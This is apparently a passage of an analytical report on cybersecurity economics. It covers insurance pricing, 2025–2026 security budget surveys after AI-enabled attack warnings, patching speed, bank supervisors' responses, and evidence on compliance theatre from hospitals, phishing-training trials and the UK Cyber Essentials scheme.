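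A firm may find cover cheap if it trusts its own, higher estimate of v over the market's. Suppose an insurer still believes that v is 10%, requires the $475,000 of protection and charges about $557,000, double the claims it expects. If v is really 30%, expected claims are $835,000, more than the premium. The premium equals expected claims when v is 20%. The firm should check that exclusions don't reduce the expected payout below the premium, and should maintain its controls while cover is cheap. Premiums could rise as quickly as they did after the ransomware surge, and a firm that had let its controls lapse would face the new prices and the new requirements at the same time.

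## Whether the AI threat has changed security budgets

A firm might also compare its own estimate of the risk with a second outside signal, other firms' budgets. A firm facing a higher breach probability can increase its security budget, reallocate the existing budget, or fix known flaws faster. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 show that firms have moved money towards software and AI. They give much weaker evidence that total budgets have risen because of AI-equipped attackers, and almost no evidence that firms now patch faster.

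### How much more firms are spending

IANS Research, which advises security chiefs, and Artico Search, which recruits them, survey security budgets every year. Average growth was 16% in 2021, 17% in 2022, 6% in 2023, 8% in 2024 and 4% in 2025, according to their *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* (2025). Jones (2026) reports in *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* that average growth was 5% in the 2026 survey, published in September. Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Security Spending Takes Priority. Most Budgets Stay Flat Or Shrink* that the median was zero, because 45% of budgets were flat and 10% shrank.

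The consulting firm BCG puts budget growth in 2025 at 12%, three times the IANS figure for the same year. Its *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026) draws on a survey of 302 security leaders, more than 80% of whom are raising budgets into 2027.

Other surveys differ just as widely. ISG's *2026 Cybersecurity Study* (2026) covers large enterprises, and RH-ISAC's *CISO Benchmark 2026* (2026) covers retailers and hospitality companies. Fast Company Middle East's *95% of companies are boosting cyber budgets* reports a survey by Exabeam, which sells security software. WisBusiness' *Survey finds cybersecurity investments on the rise amid AI growth* (2026) reports one by Experis, a brand of the staffing company ManpowerGroup.

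| Survey | Who answered, and when | Share raising budgets | Average rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| IANS and Artico Search | 587 security chiefs, April to August 2025 | 47% in 2025 | 4% |
| RH-ISAC | 201 security chiefs, before April 2026 | More than half expected a rise in 2026 | Mostly 1% to 10% where a rise was expected |
| Exabeam, in Fast Company Middle East | 750 IT decision-makers in 12 countries, early 2026 | 95% | Not given |
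| BCG | 302 security leaders, March 2026 | Over 80%, into 2027 | 12% in 2025 |
| ISG | 201 senior decision-makers, 2026 | Not given | 5% for 2026 |
| IANS and Artico, in Hinton | More than 500 US security chiefs, published September 2026 | 45% in 2026 | 5% |
| Experis, in WisBusiness | Senior technology leaders, published November 2026 | 78% | Not given |

The IANS and BCG figures differ partly because the surveys asked about different periods. IANS's 45% counts security chiefs whose budgets rose in 2026, while BCG's 80% includes plans for 2027. When IANS asked about 2027, 64% expected a rise.

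Most of the remaining gap between the two surveys probably comes from who answered them. If the IANS budgets that shrank fell by 10% on average, those that grew must have grown by about 13% to produce overall average growth of 5%. That 13% is close to BCG's 12%. Growing budgets therefore seem to have grown at similar rates in both surveys, but the share of budgets that stayed flat seems to differ.

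Budget growth varies widely by type of owner. Hinton reports average growth of 14% at companies backed by venture capital, 10% at those backed by private equity, and 1% at government bodies and non-profits. A sample split evenly between the first two groups would average 12%. A similar mix could explain BCG's figure, but BCG doesn't publish the ownership of the companies in its sample. Company size doesn't explain the gap, because 355 security chiefs at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue reported growth of 5% in 2025, according to IANS's *Large Enterprise CISOs Face Budget and Expectations Disconnect* (2026).

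Neither survey covers small firms without a security chief, which Murphy and Stone expect attackers to turn to. Both also miss some spending. In the IANS survey, 38% of organisations pay for AI out of IT, data or innovation budgets, so a firm that bought an AI scanner that way could report a flat security budget.

BCG's survey also can't show a reaction to Mythos Preview, because it ran in March, before Anthropic announced the model. Respondents had expected their security budgets to grow 7% in 2025, but the budgets grew 12%. BCG attributes much of the continuing growth to companies' need to protect their own AI systems, so AI was already raising some budgets, but mainly because companies were using it themselves.

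### What 5% would mean for the example firm

The example firm's best added spending rises by $327,000, from $347,000 to $675,000, when its breach probability goes from 10% to 30%. Its whole security budget rises by a smaller percentage because the firm already pays for other protection. According to Jones, security budgets start at about $1 million a year for companies with revenue of $100 million or less. If the example firm's budget were $1 million, including the $347,000, it would need to rise by 33%.

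| Rise in the whole budget | Added spending | Breach probability that remains | Yearly cost above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (the IANS median) | $347,000 | 6.7% | $240,000 |
| 5% (the IANS average) | $397,000 | 6.0% | $155,000 |
| 12% (BCG's average for 2025) | $467,000 | 5.3% | $76,000 |
| 33% | $675,000 | 3.9% | $0 |

A small budget increase is much better than none, because the first $50,000 removes over a third of the avoidable cost. But a firm that follows the average increase still spends far less than the optimal amount.

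A 5% rise would be enough if the firm's whole security budget were about $6.5 million. Companies in the 2025 IANS survey spent 0.69% of revenue on security, so a budget of that size implies sales of about $950 million. A large company with only $20 million at stake could therefore respond correctly to AI and still look average in a survey, but most large companies have more than that at stake.

These percentages are also not adjusted for price rises. Steve Martano of Artico Search points out in the large-company survey that small price increases on software renewals can quickly erode a flat budget.

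### Where the new money goes

In the IANS survey, 69% of security chiefs chose AI as a priority for new money. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI tops cybersecurity spending as CISOs boost budgets*, calls AI their main priority, but chiefs could choose several priorities, so those 69% did not necessarily put AI first. According to Muncaster (2026) in *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline*, automating security operations came next at 51%, and 39% chose managing logins and access rights.

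AI security tools still account for only 3% of the average security budget. The larger change is in software overall, including AI, which rose from 29% of the average budget in 2025 to 35% in 2026, while staff fell from 39% to 37%.

At those shares and with 5% growth, a $100 budget in 2025 became $105 in 2026, with staff spending staying at roughly $39 and software spending rising from $29 to about $37. Software therefore took the whole increase and nearly $3 more, which came out of areas such as outsourcing, projects, hardware and training. This calculation treats the averages as if they described one firm, and some of the AI spending may have been under another heading in 2025, when IANS had no AI category. The pattern fits Martano's remark in the 2025 survey that security chiefs get money for tools but not for more staff.

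IANS doesn't report how much security spending goes to fixing flaws. In 2025, tools for securing a company's own applications and products took about 15% of software spending, or roughly 4% of the whole budget. Many of these tools find flaws without fixing them. IT departments often install patches, so that work may not appear in a security budget.

The limited evidence suggests that the new spending is going towards finding flaws. The Information's *AI Threats Are Reshaping Where Companies Spend Their Cybersecurity Budgets* reports that buyers at big companies have significantly raised planned spending on AI models that detect flaws and on systems that monitor how employees use AI. More scanning saved the example firm nothing because its staff couldn't keep up with the flaws they already knew about. AI tools that ranked flaws or sped up fixes would be a good purchase for such a firm, but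 the surveys don't separate those uses from scanning.

BCG asked which kinds of product companies would spend more on:

| Product | Share of companies raising spending |
|---|---|
| Cloud and container security | 69% |
| Managed security services | 54% |
| Application security | 50% |
| Vulnerability assessment and management | 46% |
| Managed detection and response | 35% |
| Backup and recovery | 32% |

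The example firm's best first purchase was backups, which come near the bottom of BCG's list. Its second was outside monitoring, which falls partly under managed detection and partly under managed services. The comparison is loose because a company that already has good backups has no reason to spend more on them. The high figure for managed services is more encouraging because a firm that isn't allowed to hire can buy labour that way.

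Much of the AI spending has nothing to do with faster attackers. "AI security" can mean using AI to defend the company or protecting the AI that the company uses, and Hinton advises finance chiefs to ask which one they are paying for. Protecting AI was already the top budget priority before Mythos Preview was publicly known, according to a survey of 517 security leaders that the research company ETR (2026) published in March. Gartner expects the market for securing AI to grow by 68.7% to almost $4.8 billion in 2027, which implies about $2.8 billion in 2026, according to *Global market for securing AI likely to reach $4.8 billion in 2027* (2026), from an Indian news agency also called IANS.

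Some of this spending is justified for the example firm, whose own AI tools account for 0.4 of its 4.2 openings. It would be a mistake to spend most of the new money on securing those tools just because they are the newest risk.

### Whether firms patch faster

Verizon found a median of 43 days to fix a flaw that attackers were known to be using, across more than 13,000 organisations, according to CyberScoop. This is still the best measure from before April 2026.

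The same data suggest that firms fixed about as many of these flaws in 2025 as in 2024. IT Brew's *By the numbers* reports that the median number an organisation had to fix rose from 11 to 16, while the share that organisations fully fixed fell from 38% to 26%. Multiplying the median by the share gives about 4.2 flaws fixed in each year. This estimate is rough because it combines a median with an overall share, but it is consistent with firms' capacity to fix these flaws staying the same while the number to fix grew by nearly half.

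Security teams were already falling behind despite doing more work. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* studied how firms dealt with flaws on the same US government list. Abbasi writes that over four years the share of critical flaws still open after seven days rose from 56% to 63%, even though security teams closed 6.5 times as many tickets. For 88% of the 52 flaws that Qualys tracked in detail, firms were slower to patch than attackers were to exploit. For half of the 52, attackers had a working exploit before a patch existed, so installing patches faster would not have helped. Qualys concludes that more staff can't solve the problem, but it sells patching tools and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

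Evidence from after April concerns software makers and a few large firms. Anthropic reported in May that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. This faster patching gives customers more to install. Among customers, Bank of America brought in contractors, and some firms began rushing to install emergency patches.

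Such cases show that a firm with enough money can patch faster. They are weak evidence about the typical firm, whose patching time may have risen or fallen in 2026. Verizon's next yearly report should give the first comparable figure. A median below 43 days would be strong evidence that firms had sped up, because they will have had many more patches to install. A longer median would be harder to interpret, because a firm that sensibly delayed low-risk patches would also look slower on some measures, though less so on those limited to flaws already under attack.

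### What earlier shocks did to spending

Firms respond to their own breaches, as Target and the four companies that Gordon and colleagues studied did. Breaches at other firms seem to matter much less. In the 2026 IANS survey, only 3% of the security chiefs with growing budgets gave a major breach in their industry as a reason.

In February 2024, ransomware hit Change Healthcare, a company that processes health data and insurance claims. Currat and colleagues describe blocked claims and cash-flow problems at providers across the United States. Although the attack made the danger plain to the whole industry, healthcare was one of the three sectors with the lowest growth in security budgets in 2025, according to IANS and Artico Search. Some providers may have raised spending in 2024 and then stopped, and others may have had less to spend because the attack had delayed their income. Either way,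 any increase in budget growth had ended within about a year.

IANS and Artico attribute the large rises in security budgets in 2021 and 2022 to the economy rather than to increased danger. The rises did follow the discovery of the SolarWinds attack, in which a poisoned software update gave intruders a way into thousands of organisations, and they overlapped with the surge in ransomware. But companies were also growing quickly after the pandemic and spending more on everything, including security. When interest rates and inflation rose, growth in security budgets fell from 17% to 6% in a single year, although attackers were still active. Budgets kept growing from their higher level, but more slowly.

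Security leaders expect something similar from AI. In BCG's survey, 49% thought their companies' use of AI would raise security spending for one or two years before growth returned to normal. Only 15% expected a lasting acceleration.

Unlike a breach, Mythos Preview was a warning about attacks that had mostly not happened yet. A week after the announcement, the head of a security firm told Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos reveals a growing security gap*, that clients were panicking. The budgets reported in September show little sign of that panic. Among security chiefs whose budgets grew, 48% cited a rise in business or operational risk, a broad category that could include AI-equipped attackers. Perhaps 22% of all firms surveyed, at most, therefore raised their budgets for that kind of reason, and many of them will have had other risks in mind.

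### Pressure from bank supervisors

Banks are the only firms that authorities pressed to respond. Currat and colleagues list reactions to Mythos Preview by financial authorities in nine jurisdictions up to June 2026. The table gives six of them.

| Authority | When | What it did or asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's Financial Services Agency | 24 April | Asked for faster patching and better preparation for incidents |
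| Australia's prudential regulator | 30 April | Warned the industry that such models would make attacks likelier, faster and larger |
| US Federal Reserve | 1 May | Called on supervisors to follow developments, talk to banks of all sizes and review their own approach |
| Germany's BaFin | 12 May | Asked for faster patching, and is creating a division for short, targeted IT inspections |
| European Central Bank | 13 May | Asked banks to look harder for flaws, even minor ones, with existing AI tools, and to plan for severe disruption |
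| Bank of England, Financial Conduct Authority and Treasury | 15 May | Called for action on governance, flaws, suppliers, access and recovery |

Hong Kong's monetary authority was also forming a task force with the industry and planned a new framework for testing how well banks recover from attacks. South Africa's central bank set out what it expects of boards, and Spain's central bank asked banks to improve quality control over new software and respond to flaws faster.

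The authorities on the list mostly asked banks to act faster, and none told them how much to spend. A bank that can't patch faster with its present staff will have to spend more. BaFin's short inspections may therefore have more effect than its request, since inspectors can check when a bank installed its patches.

The European Central Bank's request could work against the German and Japanese ones. If banks also search for minor flaws, these join the same queue as the serious ones, so the extra searching makes sense only for a bank that ranks its findings or can fix more of them.

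It is hard to say how much difference the supervisors made. Bank of America made the largest known response, but its home supervisor was among those that publicly asked the least of banks. Banks were also better placed than most firms to begin with. Security budgets in financial services grew by more than 5% in 2025, and at least half of the sector's security chiefs added staff.

### Why most budgets have barely moved

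Budget timing explains some of the delay. Firms that budget by calendar year set their 2026 totals in late 2025, months before Mythos Preview. The 64% of security chiefs who expect more money in 2027 may be describing the first budgets written since then. But budget growth was already slow in 2025, and a firm that is alarmed enough can spend outside the yearly cycle, as Bank of America did.

Company finances explain changes in security budgets better than the AI threat does. The 2026 IANS report, quoted by Muncaster, names ownership and financial performance as the two organisational factors that matter most for budget growth. Of the security chiefs whose budgets shrank, 78% cited company-wide cost-cutting. *IANS Research and Artico Search Release Security Budget Benchmark Report* (Hildreth, 2025) quotes Nick Kakolowski of IANS as saying that security is "being treated like any other business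 unit". The Gordon–Loeb formula has no term for sales performance. A firm short of cash may have to spend less than the formula's optimum, but a firm that cuts security by the same percentage as everything else has not weighed the breach probability.

Security chiefs' survey answers suggest that they don't doubt the threat. In the ISG survey, 58% of respondents said their budgets were insufficient for AI-related risks. Finance chiefs may be more doubtful, but these surveys rarely ask them. Security chiefs also have a reason to say their budgets are too small.

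A staff shortage explains slow patching better than it explains flat security budgets, because at many firms the shortage is itself a result of the budget. In 2025 only 11% of security chiefs said they had enough staff, and they blamed the shortage on hiring and budget constraints, including hiring freezes. The shortage may last, because 53% of chiefs in the 2026 survey expect AI to reduce their need for additional staff. If they stop hiring before AI tools can install and test patches, the backlog of patches will grow.

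Sensible waiting can explain some of the delay in buying AI security tools. In BCG's survey, 44% of practitioners were waiting for stronger AI governance and clearer value from vendors before going further with these tools. The products are new and changing quickly, so the option to buy later has some value. This is no reason to delay tested backups, network segmentation or better prioritization of known vulnerabilities, which are old techniques with well-understood benefits. Holding the whole budget flat costs the example firm about $20,000 per month of delay.

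Firms also compare their budgets with those of their peers. IANS and Artico Search advise security chiefs to research budget trends in their sector and peer group before asking for money. Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* describes retailers raising budgets in small, routine steps and often paying for AI by moving existing money. Peer figures can help a chief persuade the finance department, but if every firm waits for the average to move, it will stay near 5% whatever happens to the breach probability. The example firm should base its 33% on its own estimate of the risk and expect to differ from its peers for a year or two.

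## Checking whether the money bought protection or paperwork

A firm can raise its security budget by 33% and end the year with the same breach probability, because some of what it buys, such as certificates, written policies and training records, is mainly for showing to other people. Compliance theatre is security activity that satisfies auditors, boards or regulators without lowering the breach probability. Much of it results from sensible decisions by people who can't observe protection directly.

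### Why a sensible firm buys appearance

Suppose the example firm's annual breach probability is 3.9% if it spent its $675,000 well, but still 30% if it spent the money on paperwork. Either way, it will probably get through the year without a breach. A board that began by thinking the two cases equally likely would need about seven years without a breach to bring the chance of the bad case down to 10%, much longer than it takes to get a certificate.

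Certificates also have financial value. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) surveyed 606 organisations that held or had once held the UK government's basic security certificate. About 59% said it eased the burden of proving their security to customers, at least to some extent. A certificate can also bring an insurance discount or a legal safe harbour.

A firm that already spends $675,000 on protection would save only about $89,000 by spending another $100,000, so it should buy a $100,000 certificate if that would bring in contracts that earn $150,000. Buying the certificate is a mistake when it replaces protection that is worth more. At $347,000 of spending, the next $100,000 of protection saves $245,000, so a firm that buys the certificate instead is $95,000 a year worse off.

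### Security tools that hospitals bought for use or for show

Most of the evidence on whether security spending buys protection comes from US hospitals, because they have to disclose breaches and there are detailed records of which security tools they use. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes substantive adopters, which build security into their daily work, from symbolic adopters, which adopt it for show. The study followed more than 5,000 hospitals from 2005 to 2013, recorded 938 breaches, and counted how many of ten tools, from firewalls to iris scanners, each hospital used.

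Hospitals with more security tools had more breaches, and in 2005 each extra tool was associated with about 40% higher odds of a breach. The researchers then used a statistical model to sort the hospitals into two groups by how their breach records changed over time. Breach risk climbed steeply in one group and was roughly flat after 2006 in the other. By 2013 the gap in breach probability was 38 percentage points. Hospitals in the group with rising risk were more often small, old, for-profit or religious, and they were slower to take up new technology. The researchers call this group symbolic adopters because these are traits that the researchers' theory linked to buying security for show.

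Nobody observed whether a hospital used its tools properly, so the label rests on the breach record and those traits. The theory also predicted that teaching hospitals would be symbolic adopters, and the result was the opposite. The symbolic group must also be small, because only 2.1% of all hospitals had a breach in 2013, and a group with at least a 38% chance of a breach can't have included much more than 5% of hospitals.

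The hospitals with the most tools were probably in more danger to begin with, since large hospitals hold more records. Angst and colleagues also used each hospital's average number of tools over the whole period, so a tool bought because of a breach counts towards explaining that breach. Their results show that counting tools is a poor way to measure safety, but not that tools cause breaches. *Where is IT in Information Security?*, based on eight years of data from 260 listed US firms, similarly concludes that security spending may not prevent breaches unless awareness of security rises with it.

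The reason for a purchase also seems to matter. *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) compared what hospitals spent before any breach with what they spent in response to one, using a sample of 2,386 hospitals over five years (Johnson, *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*). Each extra unit of spending before a breach was associated with a 4% lower breach rate, while spending after a breach made no measurable difference. Where a law required security measures, the 4% fell to about 1%.

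One explanation, from Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*, is that an organisation under a mandate may work to meet the mandate instead of analysing its own threats. But in the same estimates, a legal requirement was associated with a much lower breach rate among hospitals that spent little, so this isn't an argument for abolishing mandates. Hospitals that invest early may also be better run. Kwon and Johnson correct for this statistically, but the correction depends on assumptions about why hospitals invest.

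US rules on electronic health records allow a closer test of paperwork, because hospitals attested, or formally declared, that they met a set of standards. Researchers compared changes in breaches at hospitals that attested with those at similar hospitals that had not. The attesting hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but did not improve further the following year. Accidental breaches by their own staff rose at first and fell later. Attestation was not linked to deliberate breaches by insiders.

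Because this comparison looks at changes, a constant difference in safety between the two groups can't explain the result. But hospitals may have attested just when they were improving anyway. The pattern for outside attacks looks like a clean-up before a deadline, which has some value but isn't lasting protection. *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013), an earlier study of 243 hospitals, found that compliance had no effect on actual security in hospitals whose security operations were already mature.

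### Training that staff close within ten seconds

The evidence on phishing training is stronger because researchers have assigned it at random, so the trained employees were no safer than the others to begin with. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight monthly rounds of fake phishing emails sent to 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health in 2023. In four groups, employees who clicked on the link landed on a training page, and each group had a different kind of page. In a fifth group, they saw only an error message.

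The trained groups had an average click rate 1.7 percentage points lower. The choice of email made a much larger difference, with 1.8% of recipients clicking on a fake password notice and 30.8% on a fake change to the vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds.

Even a larger effect might not keep an attacker out, because one click can be enough. The training worked best against a fake login warning, where it cut the click rate from 3.4% to about 1.1%. If an attacker sent that email to 200 employees, the chance that at least one would click would fall only from 99.9% to 90%.

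Employees who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later email. Ho and colleagues warn that this may reflect the kind of person who finishes a lesson, because they could randomise who was offered training but not who completed it.

The hospital's compulsory yearly course was not part of the random assignment, but its timing depends largely on hire date, which should have little to do with how careful an employee is. Employees who had finished the course within the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year before.

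Other field studies mostly agree. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) attributes the benefit of such training to the periodic reminder, because employees rarely read the material. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) reproduces the negative result at large scale. Ho and colleagues cite a contrary study of 7,089 Korean organisations, in which those that spent more time on training had fewer incidents. But organisations that train more may also do other things better, and a survey can't separate their effect from that of training, as random assignment can.

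Ho and colleagues note that organisations buy phishing training partly to satisfy regulators or insurers. According to UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, a University of California programme for reducing insurance losses partly funded the trial. An insurer that requires training could learn more about whether it reduces clicks by asking customers to leave one group of staff untrained and report click rates for the trained and untrained groups.

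### What a certificate is evidence of

The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme has the most impressive numbers. It certifies organisations that have five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user access, protection against malware and prompt updates. The *Annual Review 2022* from the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that certified small and medium-sized firms were 60% less likely to need to make an insurance claim. Pye Tait Consulting cites a later NCSC figure, also based on 2022 data, of 80% fewer claims than among uncertified organisations with the same policy. *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, a November 2024 NCSC post by Anne W, gives a figure of 92%, which comes from the provider of the free insurance included with the certificate.

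There are strong signs that certified firms were safer to begin with. Pye Tait Consulting asked them how far they would have put each of the five controls in place without the scheme, and the average answers ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. Certified firms were also more worried about a successful attack, at 5.8 out of 10 compared with 3.7 for firms that had never been certified. The evaluators could not match the two groups in detail, and they add that firms may overestimate what they would have done anyway. The Record reported in 2024 that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate.

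How much of the gap this could explain depends on how much more often careless firms claim than careful ones. Suppose the certificate changes nothing, every certified firm was already careful, and a fifth of uncertified firms are careful too, which is the share of British businesses that told a 2023 survey they had all five controls. Certified firms would then make 60% fewer claims if careless firms claimed about three times as often as careful ones, 80% fewer if six times as often, and 92% fewer if fifteen times as often. A factor of three or six is easy to believe. Fifteen is less plausible, so if the 92% is right, the scheme itself probably prevents some claims.

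Even if selection explains the whole gap, a firm without the controls should still install them, because in this calculation the controls make the careful firms safer. Pye Tait Consulting cites laboratory work in which the five controls dealt with 99% of 200 flaws that attackers could exploit over the internet. In a later study of 20 small firms, the controls fully dealt with 69% of the flaws and partly with another 29%. Both studies assume that the controls are actually in place.

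Most Cyber Essentials certificates are issued without anyone testing the firm's systems. At the basic level, a firm answers questions about itself and an outside body verifies the answers. At the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the firm's systems. CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026) counts 46,245 certificates issued between July 2025 and June 2026, of which 15,185, about a third, went on to Plus.

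A company can give a wrong answer on the form by honest mistake. Marl International, a lighting manufacturer, believed it met about 90% of the requirements when it assessed itself. Its IT manager told the evaluators that the Plus assessment later found things "that weren't quite right", which the company then fixed.

The process can also produce real protection. One large business said it learned of 500 to 600 machines near the end of their supported life only because of Cyber Essentials. The NCSC describes a company that required certification across its supply chain and then had around 80% fewer incidents. Without a comparison group, it is hard to say how much of the drop the certificates caused.

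### When anyone can produce the paperwork

A certificate helps an insurer or customer only if careless firms find it harder to get than careful ones do. AI could make certificates less informative by making the supporting documents easier to write.

Suppose a security certificate earns a firm a $100,000 annual insurance discount. A careful firm already has the evidence and spends $20,000 on the application. A careless firm would have to pay consultants $150,000 to write policies it doesn't follow and records that agree with each other, so it doesn't apply. If AI can produce the same file for $30,000, both firms apply. Insurers can no longer tell them apart, so they cut the discount to what the average holder deserves, and the careful firm loses part of its reward.

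These prices are invented, and none of the studies above measured the effect. But by this reasoning, questionnaires and written policies will probably lose their value as evidence faster than outside tests of the firm's systems. That strengthens the case for insurers and large customers to use cheap automated tests.

### Measures that should move, and how to game them

A board can't wait seven years for the breach record, and counting incidents helps little. Among the certified organisations that use Cyber Essentials to manage risk from suppliers, 8% had noticed fewer incidents, 35% had not, and 57% found it too difficult to say. The board needs measures that change within months if protection has improved and stay the same if it hasn't, though all such measures can be gamed.

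| Measure | How to game it | How to make that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Time to fix serious flaws on internet-facing systems | Count only the flaws that staff have fixed, or downgrade the slow ones | Report the share still open after 14 days, using an outsider's list of flaws |
| Share of systems with monitoring, strong logins and current software | Leave forgotten machines off the list | Compare the list with a fresh scan of the network |
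| Results of unannounced attack exercises | Warn the defenders, or rule weak systems out of bounds | Have the board's audit committee choose the date and the scope |
| Time to restore a whole system from backups | Restore a small system that staff have rehearsed | Draw the system at random on the day |

The first two tricks can happen without dishonesty. If staff fix six flaws in five days each and leave four open for three months, a report that counts only fixed flaws will show an average of five days. If monitoring covers 490 of the 500 machines on a firm's list, coverage looks like 98%, but it is 82% if a scan finds another 100 unlisted machines.

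Exercises need repeating because luck plays a large part in each one. A firm whose staff miss a quarter of intruders still has a 10% chance of passing eight exercises in a row, so one success a year is weak evidence.

Other popular measures can rise without any improvement in protection:

- **Tools bought.** Among the hospitals, more tools went with more breaches.
- **Alerts counted.** The number rises when attacks increase, but also when someone installs a noisier tool. It falls when someone switches off an alarm.
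- **Flaws found.** The count can rise while the number fixed stays the same.
- **Courses completed.** A firm can reach 100% with a course that makes no difference to who clicks.

The click rate in phishing tests is the easiest measure of protection to game. In the San Diego trial, a manager could have cut the reported rate from 31% to 2% by switching to a less tempting email. A firm that uses these tests to track its breach probability should reuse the same mix of emails, or compare each result with that of an untrained group.

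The firm should record its baseline before it spends the money, and state which metrics each purchase should change. Otherwise a manager can later pick whichever metrics happened to improve as evidence of success. Someone other than the security chief should collect the figures, because the chief has a stake in the results.

### Two ways to spend $300,000

Suppose the example firm has added nothing yet, and its board approves an initial $300,000 a year. The first plan is easy to present and spends $90,000 on a self-assessed certificate and consultants to write the policies behind it, $60,000 on staff training and phishing tests, $100,000 on another scanner, and $50,000 on an AI tool that answers customers' security questionnaires. The firm already claims to have the controls the certificate covers.

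The second plan takes three $100,000 purchases from the earlier $675,000 package: offline backups with test restores, a system for ranking flaws, and the removal of old software combined with limits on what AI tools can reach. Monitoring alone would cost $250,000 and save slightly more, so a board could defend that choice too.

The table uses the earlier assumptions about what each purchase achieves. The figures for courses, old servers and recovery are also invented.

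| Measure after a year | Before | Certificate and training plan | Backup and repair plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who completed the course | 60% | 98% | 60% |
| Flaws confirmed each month | 300 | 400 | 300 |
| Certificates held | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dangerous flaws that staff fix | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Unsupported servers on the network | 40 | 40 | 5 |
| Time to restore the ordering system | Never tested | Never tested | 3 days |
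| Exercises in which staff fail to contain the testers | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| **Breach probability** | **30%** | **29% to 30%** | **20%** |
| **Expected loss** | **$6.0 million** | **$5.7 million to $6.0 million** | **$2.8 million** |

The first plan improves all three measures in the top rows and none of the four below them. In its best case, every opening through staff or passwords starts with one email to one person, and training removes about an eighth of those openings, the same share by which it reduced clicks in the trial. The plan would then save about $280,000, slightly less than it costs. If attackers email everyone, the saving is close to zero.

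The second plan saves about $3.2 million a year. It doesn't improve the results of the attack exercises, because none of its purchases helps staff contain an intruder. If those results did improve sharply, the board should ask whether someone had made the exercises easier. The plan may also look worse at first, because the initial attempt to restore a system may fail and the search for old software may turn up unreported servers.

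Breach records would be a poor way to compare the two. In about three years out of four, a firm on the second plan would show no advantage, because neither firm would have a serious breach, both would, or only the better-protected one would. The share of dangerous flaws fixed would reveal the difference within a few months.

The certificate may still be worth its $90,000 if an important customer requires it. The firm should then charge it to the sales budget, where managers can compare its cost with the profit on the contract, and keep the $300,000 for protection.
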